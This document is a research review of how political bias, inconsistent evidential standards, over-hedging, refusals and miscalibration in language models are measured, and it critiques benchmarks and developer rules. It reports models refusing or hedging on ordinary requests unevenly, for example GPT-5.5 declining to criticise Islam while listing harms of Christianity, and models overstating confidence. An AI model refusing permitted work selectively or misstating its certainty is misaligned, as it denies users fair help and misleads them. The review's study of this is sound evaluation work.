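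The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States, introduced a stricter test in May 2026 in *Reducing Political Manipulation*. It uses 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The test works as follows:

1. Each subject appears in five kinds of request. They ask for a paragraph, for evidence, for an argument, to be told how good or bad the subject is, and to be told the same without holding back.
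2. Each request comes in four versions, which call the subject good, bad, right or wrong. That makes 1,000 pairs of answers per model.
3. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge compares the two answers in a pair and finds no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. These verdicts are worth 100, 50 and 0 per cent.
4. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

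The judge looking for bias receives a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, "Epistemic Double Standards", contains two techniques that apply different evidential standards to different sides. Asymmetric skepticism means demanding caveats and rigorous proof for one side's claims while accepting the other side's at face value. Weaponized nuance means calling a question complex only when the plain conclusion is inconvenient.

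The table gives both scores, along with the results when the Center ran Anthropic's test on the same models.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

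A model with slight bias in every pair would score 50 per cent for Sentiment Consistency, and all five models scored lower. But the judge gives each pair a single verdict covering all seven categories, so a low score might come from unequal demands for proof, emotive words or the order of the points, and the score doesn't show which.

"Helpfulness Consistency" is also a misleading name. The score averages how helpful the answers are, without comparing left and right. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 per cent, as would a model that partly helped both.

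The two scores are more informative together. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 48.6 per cent for sentiment but only 24.4 per cent for helpfulness, as would be expected of a model that is cautious with everyone. Newer models have not improved steadily. GPT-5 scored 42.6 per cent for sentiment and 86.8 per cent for helpfulness, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 35.4 and 50.8 per cent.

### Why the two tests disagree

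Three of these models score about 90 per cent on Anthropic's test and about 40 per cent on Sentiment Consistency, but the two tests use different kinds of pairs. Anthropic's paired requests usually take opposite sides of one dispute, so both answers can draw on the same facts. The Center's pairs often cover two separate subjects, such as Islam and Christianity, which have different histories, institutions and critics.

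The Center's judge also has many more ways to find a difference. If two answers had a 2 per cent chance of differing by accident on each of the 38 techniques, about 54 per cent of pairs would differ on at least one. This figure is only an illustration, because the judge uses the list as a guide and doesn't check every item.

The benchmark has no neutral pairs, so researchers can't tell how much of the shortfall is accidental. They could add pairs such as Mozart and Beethoven, or tea and coffee, with the same requests. If models scored 45 per cent on those, politics would explain little of the shortfall on the political pairs, where they scored 40 per cent. If they scored 90 per cent, politics would explain most of it. Neutral pairs would also allow a comparison by topic, which neither test now offers.

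The wording of the requests accounts for much of the low helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.0 per cent when asked for evidence and 89.6 when asked for an argument, but 38.9 when asked to say how good or bad something was. GPT-5.5 scored 89.4, 76.2 and 63.7 on the same three types of request. When a user asks for an argument, it is clear that the answer will be one-sided. "Tell me how bad capitalism is" could be a request for an argument or for the model's own assessment, and an honest assessment might need several caveats.

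The helpfulness judge treats those caveats as faults. Its instructions allow a brief caveat but penalise substantial hedging, and they reward persuasive writing, including emotional appeals. They don't tell the judge to check whether the evidence justified the hedging. Anthropic's test reports caveats separately from its main score, so a model can add them to both answers and still pass.

### When the evidence is unequal

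A more serious objection is that equal treatment shows an equal standard only if the evidence for both subjects is equally strong. Another of the Center's pairs is drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs. If three-quarters of the good studies favoured one policy, a model that judged every study by its design would cite more and better evidence for that policy and qualify its case for the other more heavily. A judge looking for asymmetry could mark the model down even though it had applied one standard throughout. Anthropic's test has the same weakness, since it checks for similar strength of evidence on both sides.

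For some of the pairs, it is hard to say what equal evidence would mean. Empathy is a human capacity and logic is a method of reasoning, so evidence that one is "wrong" has no obvious counterpart for the other. Systemic racism and rugged individualism are an even worse match. People on the left typically argue that systemic racism exists, not that it is good, and they are also more likely to criticise rugged individualism, so asking how bad each one is invites a left-leaning answer both times. A model that condemned systemic racism and praised individualism might just be expressing a common view of both, but under the judge's instructions this would count as favouring the right.

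*Reducing Political Manipulation* argues in partial reply that bias consists of inconsistent treatment, so a strong opinion is not in itself a bias. Someone who hates all animals equally, for example, isn't biased against cats. Any single caveat may be defensible, but a pattern across many pairs is harder to excuse. The paper also lists false balance among its 38 techniques, and says that its training method targets only the disputed gap between left and right while preserving consensus positions.

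A pattern of differences would be stronger evidence of bias if the score took account of direction. If the evidence favoured the left in some pairs and the right in others, a fair model's differences would tend to cancel out, while a biased model's would point mostly one way. The judge records which side each difference favours, but Sentiment Consistency counts differences in either direction as faults. Including false balance on the list doesn't solve the problem either, because the judge receives no information about the evidence for either subject and must rely on what it learned in its own training.

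The objection has less force when a model gives a reason in one case and doesn't apply it in the other. In one of the published examples, GPT-5.5 received the same negative request about Islam and about Christianity. It declined to attack "Islam or any religion" as a whole, and offered to criticize particular laws, governments and movements instead. For Christianity, it wrote a ten-point list of harms, though it added that many Christians are compassionate and that Christianity is not a single thing. Differences in the historical record might justify different criticisms, but a rule against attacking any religion applies to both whatever the evidence, and the model followed it only for Islam.

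A test could separate these cases by using specific claims instead of broad subjects. Experts from both political sides, who hadn't seen the model's answers, could rate how well the research supports each claim. The researcher would then pair each claim from the left with a similarly rated claim from the right. If the model still hedged the right's claims twice as often, unequal evidence would no longer be a plausible explanation.

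### Refusals and governments

Refusals are easier to count than hedges, but the format of a question can affect how a model responds. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' positions on politicians' social media posts with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended replies and comments. The methods sometimes gave different positions, though this doesn't necessarily mean that a model's underlying position is unstable, partly because open-ended answers need interpretation. Refusal rates may also differ between formats, so researchers should count refusals in more than one.

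On questions about governments, a model might also protect the state where its developer is based. The comparison of US and Chinese models described earlier found a wider gap in refusals on political prompts than on harmful ones, but the result depended heavily on which eight models it included. A refusal rate would also miss a model that answers by defending the government.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded models' positions on disputes involving states. Every model except DeepSeek's agreed that China does not respect minority rights. DeepSeek's model supported China's construction of artificial islands, and so did the model from Mistral, a French company, so the developer's home country can't explain every pro-Chinese answer. On the Kuril Islands, which Russia holds and Japan claims, the same two models supported Russia and the rest supported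 Japan.

A single answer is weak evidence either way. All the models changed position at least once when the researchers reworded a question, and Mistral's model reversed its position in 11 cases. On Kashmir, every model supported India except OpenAI's o3-mini, which stayed neutral. Since the disputes mix facts, law and values, these positions alone don't show what evidence would have changed a model's position.

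A test of whether a model protects its home government should include requests to criticise and to praise that government, and the same requests about foreign governments. If a model refuses 40 per cent of both kinds of request about its home government's record on minority rights, but only 5 per cent of either kind about other governments, it is avoiding the subject, which is a difference by topic. If it refuses 40 per cent of requests to criticise its home government but only 5 per cent of requests to praise it, and refuses both kinds equally often for other governments, it is protecting its home government, which is a difference by side.

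The researcher should also supply a report on each country's treatment of minorities, with the same methods and equally serious findings. A model might answer every question but call the report on its home government "disputed" while presenting the report on a foreign government as fact. Its answers would then hold criticism of its home government to a higher standard of evidence.

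## Testing accuracy and calibration

Whether a model hedges too much or too little depends on how often it is right. A researcher can check this on questions with known answers by asking the model how confident it is in each answer and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

### Measuring overconfidence

A calibrated model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure departures from this as

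overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means the model is underconfident. Overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, so researchers often report the expected calibration error as well. To calculate it, they sort the answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps regardless of sign, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They can also use the Brier score described earlier, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower Brier scores are better.

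In an invented example, a model answers 200 contested questions, each with 80 per cent confidence. Half its answers favour the left and half favour the right.

| Invented results | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 70% | 10 points | 0.220 |
| Answers favouring the left | 78% | 2 points | 0.172 |
| Answers favouring the right | 62% | 18 points | 0.268 |

The gap averages 10 points, but it is 2 points on one side and 18 on the other. With only 100 answers per side, the 16-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 28.5 points.

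The Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. When confidence is constant, the score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of the overconfidence. For the answers favouring the right, that is 0.236 + 0.032. Even if the model had stated 62 per cent confidence in those answers, matching its accuracy, it would have scored 0.236, which is worse than its score for the answers favouring the left. A higher Brier score on contested questions may therefore only mean that the questions are harder.

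Researchers must group the model's answers by the side they support, not by the side that turned out to be right. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of days. Grouping those forecasts by the actual weather would hide this, because they would all look right on wet days and wrong on dry ones.

### Numbers, wording and token probabilities

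Researchers can read a model's confidence from a number it states, from the wording of its answer, or from its token probabilities, the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or word fragment. These measures can disagree, and the same measure can give different results depending on how the question is asked. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash for a confidence figure with each answer to 99 trivia questions. The figures matched its accuracy of 91 per cent to within about 3 points on average. But when a second message asked how likely each answer was to be right, its average confidence was 78 per cent. A test should therefore ask for confidence in the same way on contested and neutral questions.

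Token probabilities can make a model look overconfident when it declines to answer. *PROOF* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B had 98 per cent average confidence in its multiple-choice answers but only 7 per cent accuracy, partly because it nearly always chose "I don't know". A model that chose this option mainly on political questions could look most overconfident on those questions, even though it answered them more cautiously than the others.

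Wording is the signal of a model's confidence that most users see. *Wrong with Confidence* classed 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers as unhedged, but only 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The rest of the unhedged answers were plain statements or contained milder qualifiers, including "likely", which many readers would consider a hedge.

Models can also change how certain a claim sounds when they restate it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen a claim as to weaken it. Researchers could run the same test on findings about immigration or gun control to see whether models strengthen findings equally regardless of which side they support.

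### How overconfident models usually are

A model's overconfidence on contested questions matters only relative to its usual overconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic, reading and other tasks. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The overall gap of 10 points in the invented example would therefore be ordinary, and only the difference between the sides would need explaining.

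The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they estimated a person's age at death and the chance that the estimate was within a given number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, they put the chance at 34 per cent on average, when it was actually about 10 per cent. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than their accuracy did.

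This hard-easy effect could look like a political double standard. If a model gets 60 per cent of contested questions right and 80 per cent of neutral ones, it will probably be more overconfident on the contested questions even if their political content has no effect. This is another reason to match contested and neutral questions for difficulty.

Newer models differ too much in calibration for a single baseline to suit them all. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of 15 models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent Claude models understated their confidence when identifying who wrote a text, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43 per cent confidence and was right 5 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign higher confidence to an answer when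 it appears as their own rather than the user's. Researchers who presented contested claims as the user's and neutral claims as the model's would measure this effect along with any difference in evidential standards.

### Economic claims with published answers

The most direct test of accuracy on contested factual claims comes from economics. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, built it as follows:

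1. They took 10,490 pairs of a cause and an outcome from studies in leading economics and finance journals. The correct answer was the effect that the study reported: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed one.
2. Without seeing the result, four language models predicted the effect that a supporter of government intervention would expect and the effect that a supporter of free markets would expect.
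3. A pair counted as contested if the majority predictions for the two sides differed, as they did for 1,056 pairs.
4. In 878 of these, the published effect matched one side's expectation. It matched the intervention side 507 times and the market side 371 times.
5. Twenty models then read a paragraph about each study's setting and predicted the effect.

Closed models got 60.8 per cent of contested pairs right and 74.5 per cent of the others, while models with downloadable weights got 51.7 and 63.8 per cent. Much of the difference may come from the 178 contested pairs whose result matched neither side. The published averages imply that closed models got about 21 per cent of these right, compared with 69 per cent of the other 878 contested pairs. If such results are more common among contested pairs than among the others, models would do worse on contested pairs regardless of the politics.

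Accuracy also differed by side. The table shows how often each model was right when the published effect matched each side's expectation.

| Model | Intervention results | Market results | Gap in points | Directional bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 58.0% | +13.6 | +6.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67.1% | 53.4% | +13.7 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9% | 57.1% | +9.7 | +3.7 |
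| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| Grok 3 | 75.7% | 66.6% | +9.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4-1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
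| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.1% | 41.8% | +9.3 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 60.0% | 50.7% | +9.3 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 60.7% | 49.3% | +11.4 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Qwen 3-14B | 67.7% | 51.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 72.2% | 57.1% | +15.0 | +10.0 |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the published effect matched the intervention side. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for the rest. It was widest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, and was only 1.0 point in trade.

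However, this comparison sorts questions by the true answer, as in the rain example. About 58 per cent of the 878 published effects matched the intervention side. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 58 per cent of the time. It would get 79 per cent of the intervention results right and 71 per cent of the market results. This 8-point gap is close to the closed models' average gap, but it would reflect only how often each kind of result appears in the journals.

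The directional bias score handles this problem better:

directional bias = 100 × (errors favouring intervention − errors favouring markets) / all errors

The guessing model would score zero because it would err equally often in each direction. Closed models averaged +2.3 and the others +7.3. Among predictions that matched one side, 59.5 per cent favoured intervention, compared with 57.7 per cent of the published results, so on average the models leaned only slightly further towards intervention than the studies did. Some, such as Qwen 3-8B, leaned much further, while Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards markets.

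Lee and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because the market results were harder to predict. They matched the two groups of results on subject and on difficulty ratings from GPT-5-mini, and the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. Matching doesn't rule out guessing from the published record, since a model that predicts intervention results more often would also do so in the matched set.

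### Is the answer key secure?

The correct answer to each question in this test comes from one study in one setting. Estimates of the effect of minimum wages on jobs are positive in some studies and negative in others, so two good studies could give opposite answers. A model that gave the usual finding by default would be marked wrong whenever the chosen study was an exception, unless the paragraph describing the setting explained why the result differed.

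Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published record may be skewed. If journals more readily accept papers showing that an intervention worked, both the answer key and the models' training text will overrepresent those results. Two economics professors reviewed the ideological labels for 126 pairs, and one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent, but they did not recheck the published effects. A more reliable answer key would include only effects that several research groups had found with different data.

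The main test also collected no confidence figures, so it measured accuracy but not calibration. In a smaller analysis of GPT-4o, with a solved example in the prompt, average token confidence ranged from 64 to 75 per cent and accuracy from 44 to 63 per cent. GPT-4o was overconfident in every condition, but the analysis again grouped questions by the true answer and included no uncontested questions for comparison.

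### False claims about world leaders

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested whether a model's opinion of a leader affects which false claims it accepts. They first asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate six leaders. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably overall.

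Chang and colleagues then instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold an opinion of a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and asked how much they agreed with misleading statements about the leader. A more favourable opinion strongly increased agreement with flattering statements. It usually reduced agreement with attacking statements, but this effect was weak in GPT-4o and almost absent in DeepSeek when the target was Macron or Xi.

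The experiment shows that an assigned opinion can change which claims a model accepts, much as political personas changed how models read evidence in the study by Dash and colleagues. It doesn't show that the models' own ratings have the same effect. The experiment also used only one flattering and one attacking statement for each leader, and the two could differ greatly in plausibility. For Putin, the flattering statement was that he rides bears, and the attacking one was that he ordered the destruction of all COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles.

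A test with only false statements also can't distinguish accuracy from a general reluctance to agree. According to *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model rejected false claims about a far-right German party more strongly than false claims about other parties. Rejecting them was correct, but if the model also rejected true claims about that party more often than true claims about other parties, it would be applying a stricter standard to claims about that party. Researchers could check this by pairing each false statement with a true one that is equally flattering or damaging.

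### Questions without an agreed answer

Calibration is hard to measure on contested questions, mainly because many have no answer that both sides accept. Accuracy has no agreed meaning for purely moral questions, and on factual ones, a mistake in the answer key looks like overconfidence in the model. When Meyer and colleagues checked their trivia answer key by hand, DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy rose from 86 to 91 per cent. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer was disputed.

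Errors in an answer key could fall mainly on one political side. Suppose a model states 80 per cent confidence in its answers and is correct 80 per cent of the time, whichever side the answers favour. If the key wrongly rejects ten of every hundred answers that favour the political right, the model's measured accuracy on those answers will be 70 per cent, and it will appear overconfident by 10 points on that side only.

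Researchers can use several substitutes for an agreed answer, but each covers only some questions. Replicated studies suit causal claims, though few contested claims have enough of them, and those that do may be the easier ones. Official statistics can show whether violent crime fell last year, but not why. A researcher could choose some figures unwelcome to each side, ask a model for an 80 per cent confidence range for each figure, and count how often the ranges contain the true figures.

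Researchers can check a model's confidence in a claim against expert assessments of the evidence, without knowing whether the claim is true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many of its findings with the level of confidence that the evidence supports. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid the labels on 300 statements and asked models to guess them from four options. Without web search, the best model was right 48.7 per cent of the time, and nearly all the models overstated the scientists' confidence, especially on statements labelled low or medium. With search, accuracy reached 89.3 per cent, perhaps because the model could find the labels. A survey of economists could be used in the same way for claims about wages or trade, if the economists rated the strength of the evidence instead of giving their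 own policy views.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are convenient for testing accuracy, but the selection of statements can distort the results. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that, among 35,014 statements checked by US organisations, the false ones were 88.1 per cent more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats. This could reflect which statements the fact-checkers chose. A model that associated mentions of Democrats with falsehood would score better on such a set without weighing any evidence.

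*Polistemics* avoids the need for outside answers by scoring certainty against a supplied text. This works for questions about what a party has said, but not for questions about whether the party is right. The Martingale Score, described earlier, also needs no answer key, but it can't show whether a model's first answer was overconfident.

### Political forecasts

Forecasts eventually resolve, so both sides can usually accept the result. But an election result doesn't show whether the winner's policies work. Even the outcome of a forecast about employment after a minimum wage rise wouldn't show what employment would have been without the rise.

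No published study appears to compare calibration on contested and neutral questions matched for difficulty. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tests that report results by subject. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The table shows Brier scores for two of the models on events that happened after their training data ended.

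| Subject | Questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Sport | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |

Opus 4.1 did better on both political subjects than on sport, while Opus 4.6 did worse. With so few political questions, some of this could be chance.

Brier scores also depend on how one-sided the outcomes are. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.172 on 24 election questions and 0.193 on 83 sports questions, where lower is better. Only 21 per cent of the election questions resolved as "yes", so answering 21 per cent every time would have scored 0.165. Answering every sports question with the share of those that resolved as "yes" would have scored 0.227. Compared with these constant guesses, the model did slightly worse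 on elections and better on sport, though 24 questions are too few to rely on. The published breakdown leaves out the 55 questions classed as politics.

Other tests have not found a general weakness on political subjects. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that all the models it tested forecast politics better than economics, and *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics.

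Researchers should score forecasts against outcomes instead of market prices, which have their own errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades and found that prices in political markets stay too close to 50 per cent. A well-calibrated model could therefore look overconfident when compared with those prices.

Researchers need to record the direction of each error to find a difference between political sides. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' predictions of voters' opinions during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. All nine model set-ups overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, with a median prediction about 10 to 15 points above the polls. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. This difference could reflect a political lean, but the models may also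 have had less recent polling on Harris to learn from, because she had been the candidate for only a few months. Claude 3 Haiku also made predictions for Trump but declined to make them for Harris, which complicates the comparison.

Different models can also err in opposite directions on the same election. In a simulation of South Korea's 2025 presidential election, *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 overestimated the progressive candidate by 11.8 points and EXAONE overestimated the conservative by 17.2. A stronger test would cover many elections and ask for each candidate's probability of winning. If a model's 70 per cent forecasts came true 70 per cent of the time for conservatives but only 55 per cent of the time for progressives, it would be overconfident about progressives' chances. Forecasts of close sports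 fixtures could show how much error to expect when politics is not involved.

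## What a consistent standard would require

A test can show that a model treats two claims differently, but calling the difference a fault requires a rule against it. Developers and the US government have written relevant rules, which generally require models to follow the evidence and stay neutral on contested questions but give little guidance for when these aims conflict.

### The rules that developers and the US government have written

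Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are long documents on how the companies' models should behave. xAI has published the system prompts for its Grok models since May 2025. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both conditions into their contracts.

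| Rules | Factual questions | Moral questions | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Match confidence to the evidence | Show the same rigour as on factual claims, but volunteer no political opinions | Disagree with experts and official bodies when there is good reason |
| OpenAI | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support | Give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental rights violations | Rely on reliable sources and cite them when appropriate |
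| xAI, July 2025 | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Research subjective claims in sources from all parties | Assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased |
| US order | Be truthful, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Do not favour an ideology | No rule for deciding which information is reliable |

The entries for OpenAI come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

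On factual questions, Anthropic comes close to asking for a single standard. It wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree, and it calls vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It also asks Claude to offer several perspectives based on a lack of consensus, not on how loudly people argue.

Anthropic's rules on opinions depend more on the topic. Since early 2024, it has trained models to have character traits that include a reluctance to take sides on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Another trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This second trait could interfere with accuracy, because when the evidence supports a claim that one party makes, an accurate answer may sound like that party.

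Under OpenAI's guidelines, whether a model should take a stance depends largely on whether a valid opposing view exists. Models should take no stance on legalising euthanasia but should state clearly that slavery is wrong. The sample answers apply the same test outside politics. Whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder gets a balanced answer, while whether tall people should be allowed to play sports gets a plain yes. The guidelines offer no procedure for deciding which opposing views are valid.

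OpenAI also wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". If 40 per cent of the public holds a view that 5 per cent of the good studies support, going by acceptance would give it eight times as much attention as going by evidence. OpenAI doesn't rank the two criteria in this instruction, or specify whether acceptance means acceptance by experts or by everyone.

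Another part of the *Model Spec* comes closer to an evidential standard. OpenAI tells models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", and gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same proof and must get the same score. The political equivalent would be two studies with the same method and opposite results, though OpenAI doesn't draw that parallel. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, whereas developers and users can change the default of neutrality.

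The July 2025 instructions for Grok called for diverse sources representing all parties on current events, subjective claims and statistics alike. That makes sense for a dispute about values, but on last year's murder rate, the parties' views add little to the official count. The instructions also assumed that media viewpoints are biased, which holds media sources to a stricter standard regardless of each outlet's record.

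The US order has a similar problem with topics. Its neutrality condition is worded generally, but its examples of ideology, which include unconscious bias and systemic racism, come from one side of American politics. Whether employers discriminate without intending to is at least partly a factual question, and researchers have run experiments on it. A supplier that trained a model to treat unintentional discrimination as dogma would satisfy one reading of the neutrality condition but violate the truth-seeking condition. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. This disclosure helps outsiders look for a rule like that but doesn't test the rule's effects.

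### Keeping quiet about opinions, but not about evidence

Developers have reasons for making models reticent. OpenAI regards forming opinions as part of human autonomy. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Both reasons concern a model's influence, not the strength of the evidence. They could justify a model declining to say whether taxes should rise, but not giving a misleading account of what higher taxes do.

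OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives the case for and against and takes no side, but it treats two of the claims differently. It states directly that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, but attributes to "opponents" the claim that they could discourage investment. The asymmetry is slight, since the answer also states a later warning about tax havens directly. Still, both effects are questions for research, and the answer gives no estimate of either.

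Suppose a user gives a model two studies, each of a single state that raised its top rate of income tax. One finds that revenue rose. The other finds that it did not, because so many high earners left. The model replies that research shows higher taxes raise revenue, though critics cite a study of just one state in which high earners moved away. This reply obeys the rule on opinions, since it expresses none, uses neutral words and gives each side about the same space. It still applies a double standard, because both studies covered just one state and the model counted that against only one of them.

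This answer would pass a check for balance, and adding a third perspective wouldn't fix it, because the fault lies in how the model described the evidence. The model should split the question in two. It should report what the studies found and how far to trust them, by the standard it uses everywhere, and decline to take a side only on the choice between revenue, growth and fairness. Some users will still infer an opinion from the facts, but a rule strict enough to prevent that would require the model to hide or blur any evidence that favoured one side.

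### Loi's epistemic constitution

Loi proposes that developers write an "epistemic constitution" for their models. It would set out how a model should weigh evidence, when the identity of a source should matter and how to express uncertainty. Loi bases the idea on Anthropic's practice of training models on written ethical principles. Making the rules explicit would let people inspect, challenge and revise them.

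Loi distinguishes two ways to write a constitution. A "Platonic" constitution assumes that there is a correct standard of reasoning and that a central authority can specify it. Under its default rule, a model judges an argument by its logic and evidence and ignores who made it. The name comes from Karl Popper's criticism of political theories that claim privileged access to the truth.

A "Liberal" constitution (the term is not partisan here) privileges no single standard. It sets procedures that let people with different views reason together. Loi adapts its test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: a policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants a cooperative and self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. Confirmation bias is always a defect on the Platonic view, but on the Liberal view it may be useful in a debate, where each side looks for evidence and the other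 challenges it, and objectionable where nobody is there to respond.

Loi prefers the Liberal version, starting from the earlier point that ignoring the speaker throws away evidence. A Platonic designer could accept this and add rules about speakers, such as giving equal extra credit to anyone who argues against their own side. Loi replies that equal credit would often be wrong, because some people lose more than others by breaking ranks, and that a list of exceptions would never be complete. Loi concludes that designers can't specify correct judgement in advance and should instead build models that can reason about such cases, explain themselves and change their policies when someone gives them a good reason.

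Eight principles follow from this:

- **Transparency:** the model shows its reasons, without presenting them as a verified record of how it computed the answer.
- **Costly signal crediting:** testimony gains weight when it really cost the speaker something and the cost is a reason to trust it.
- **Challenge-responsiveness:** the model meets objections with reasons.
- **Revisability:** it changes its policies for good reasons, but not under social pressure alone.
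- **Calibration:** it neither overstates its certainty nor hedges more than the uncertainty warrants.
- **Provenance:** it shows whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a search.
- **Representation fairness:** people on each side can recognise their position in its account.
- **Gaming resistance:** its judgement stays stable when only the rhetorical framing changes.

Loi adds four "orientations" for judging testimony. The model should work out what position to expect from a speaker, based on documented commitments and not stereotypes. It should also ask what the speaker would lose by departing from that position, whether it can check the claim directly, and who is in a position to know. An oncologist, for example, is better placed than a nutritionist to judge whether chemotherapy works.

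The proposal is hard to audit. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different judgements, so a model that credited dissenters from only one side could be defended on the grounds that it had weighed the drawbacks in context. Loi requires the same logic for both sides, but leaves it to future work to turn the principles into auditable standards. Loi also leaves open whether current models could follow them.

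The word "reasonably" also raises a problem. People who distrust scientific institutions may reject any rule that relies on those institutions. Calling their objection unreasonable requires a standard of good reasoning, which a Liberal constitution was supposed to avoid fixing in advance. Loi answers that the Liberal approach makes substantive claims about evidence but leaves them open to challenge. That works better for a long-running public debate than for a developer who has to decide this month what a model should do.

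The argument that nobody can specify correct judgement also has limits. It is persuasive about how hard it is to dissent at a particular think tank, but much weaker about two studies with identical methods, where a fixed rule works well. Loi's treatment of mixed cases allows such rules, since the model would judge logic and calculations without regard to the source and consider the source only for premises that rest on testimony. Developers could therefore set fixed rules for logic and calculations and use Loi's procedures for testimony.

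### Requirements that a test could check

Developers have begun to test models against their own rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's document. Such tests can only be as exact as the rule behind them, and "objective" or "balanced" leaves a judge a great deal of room. Five more specific requirements would leave less:

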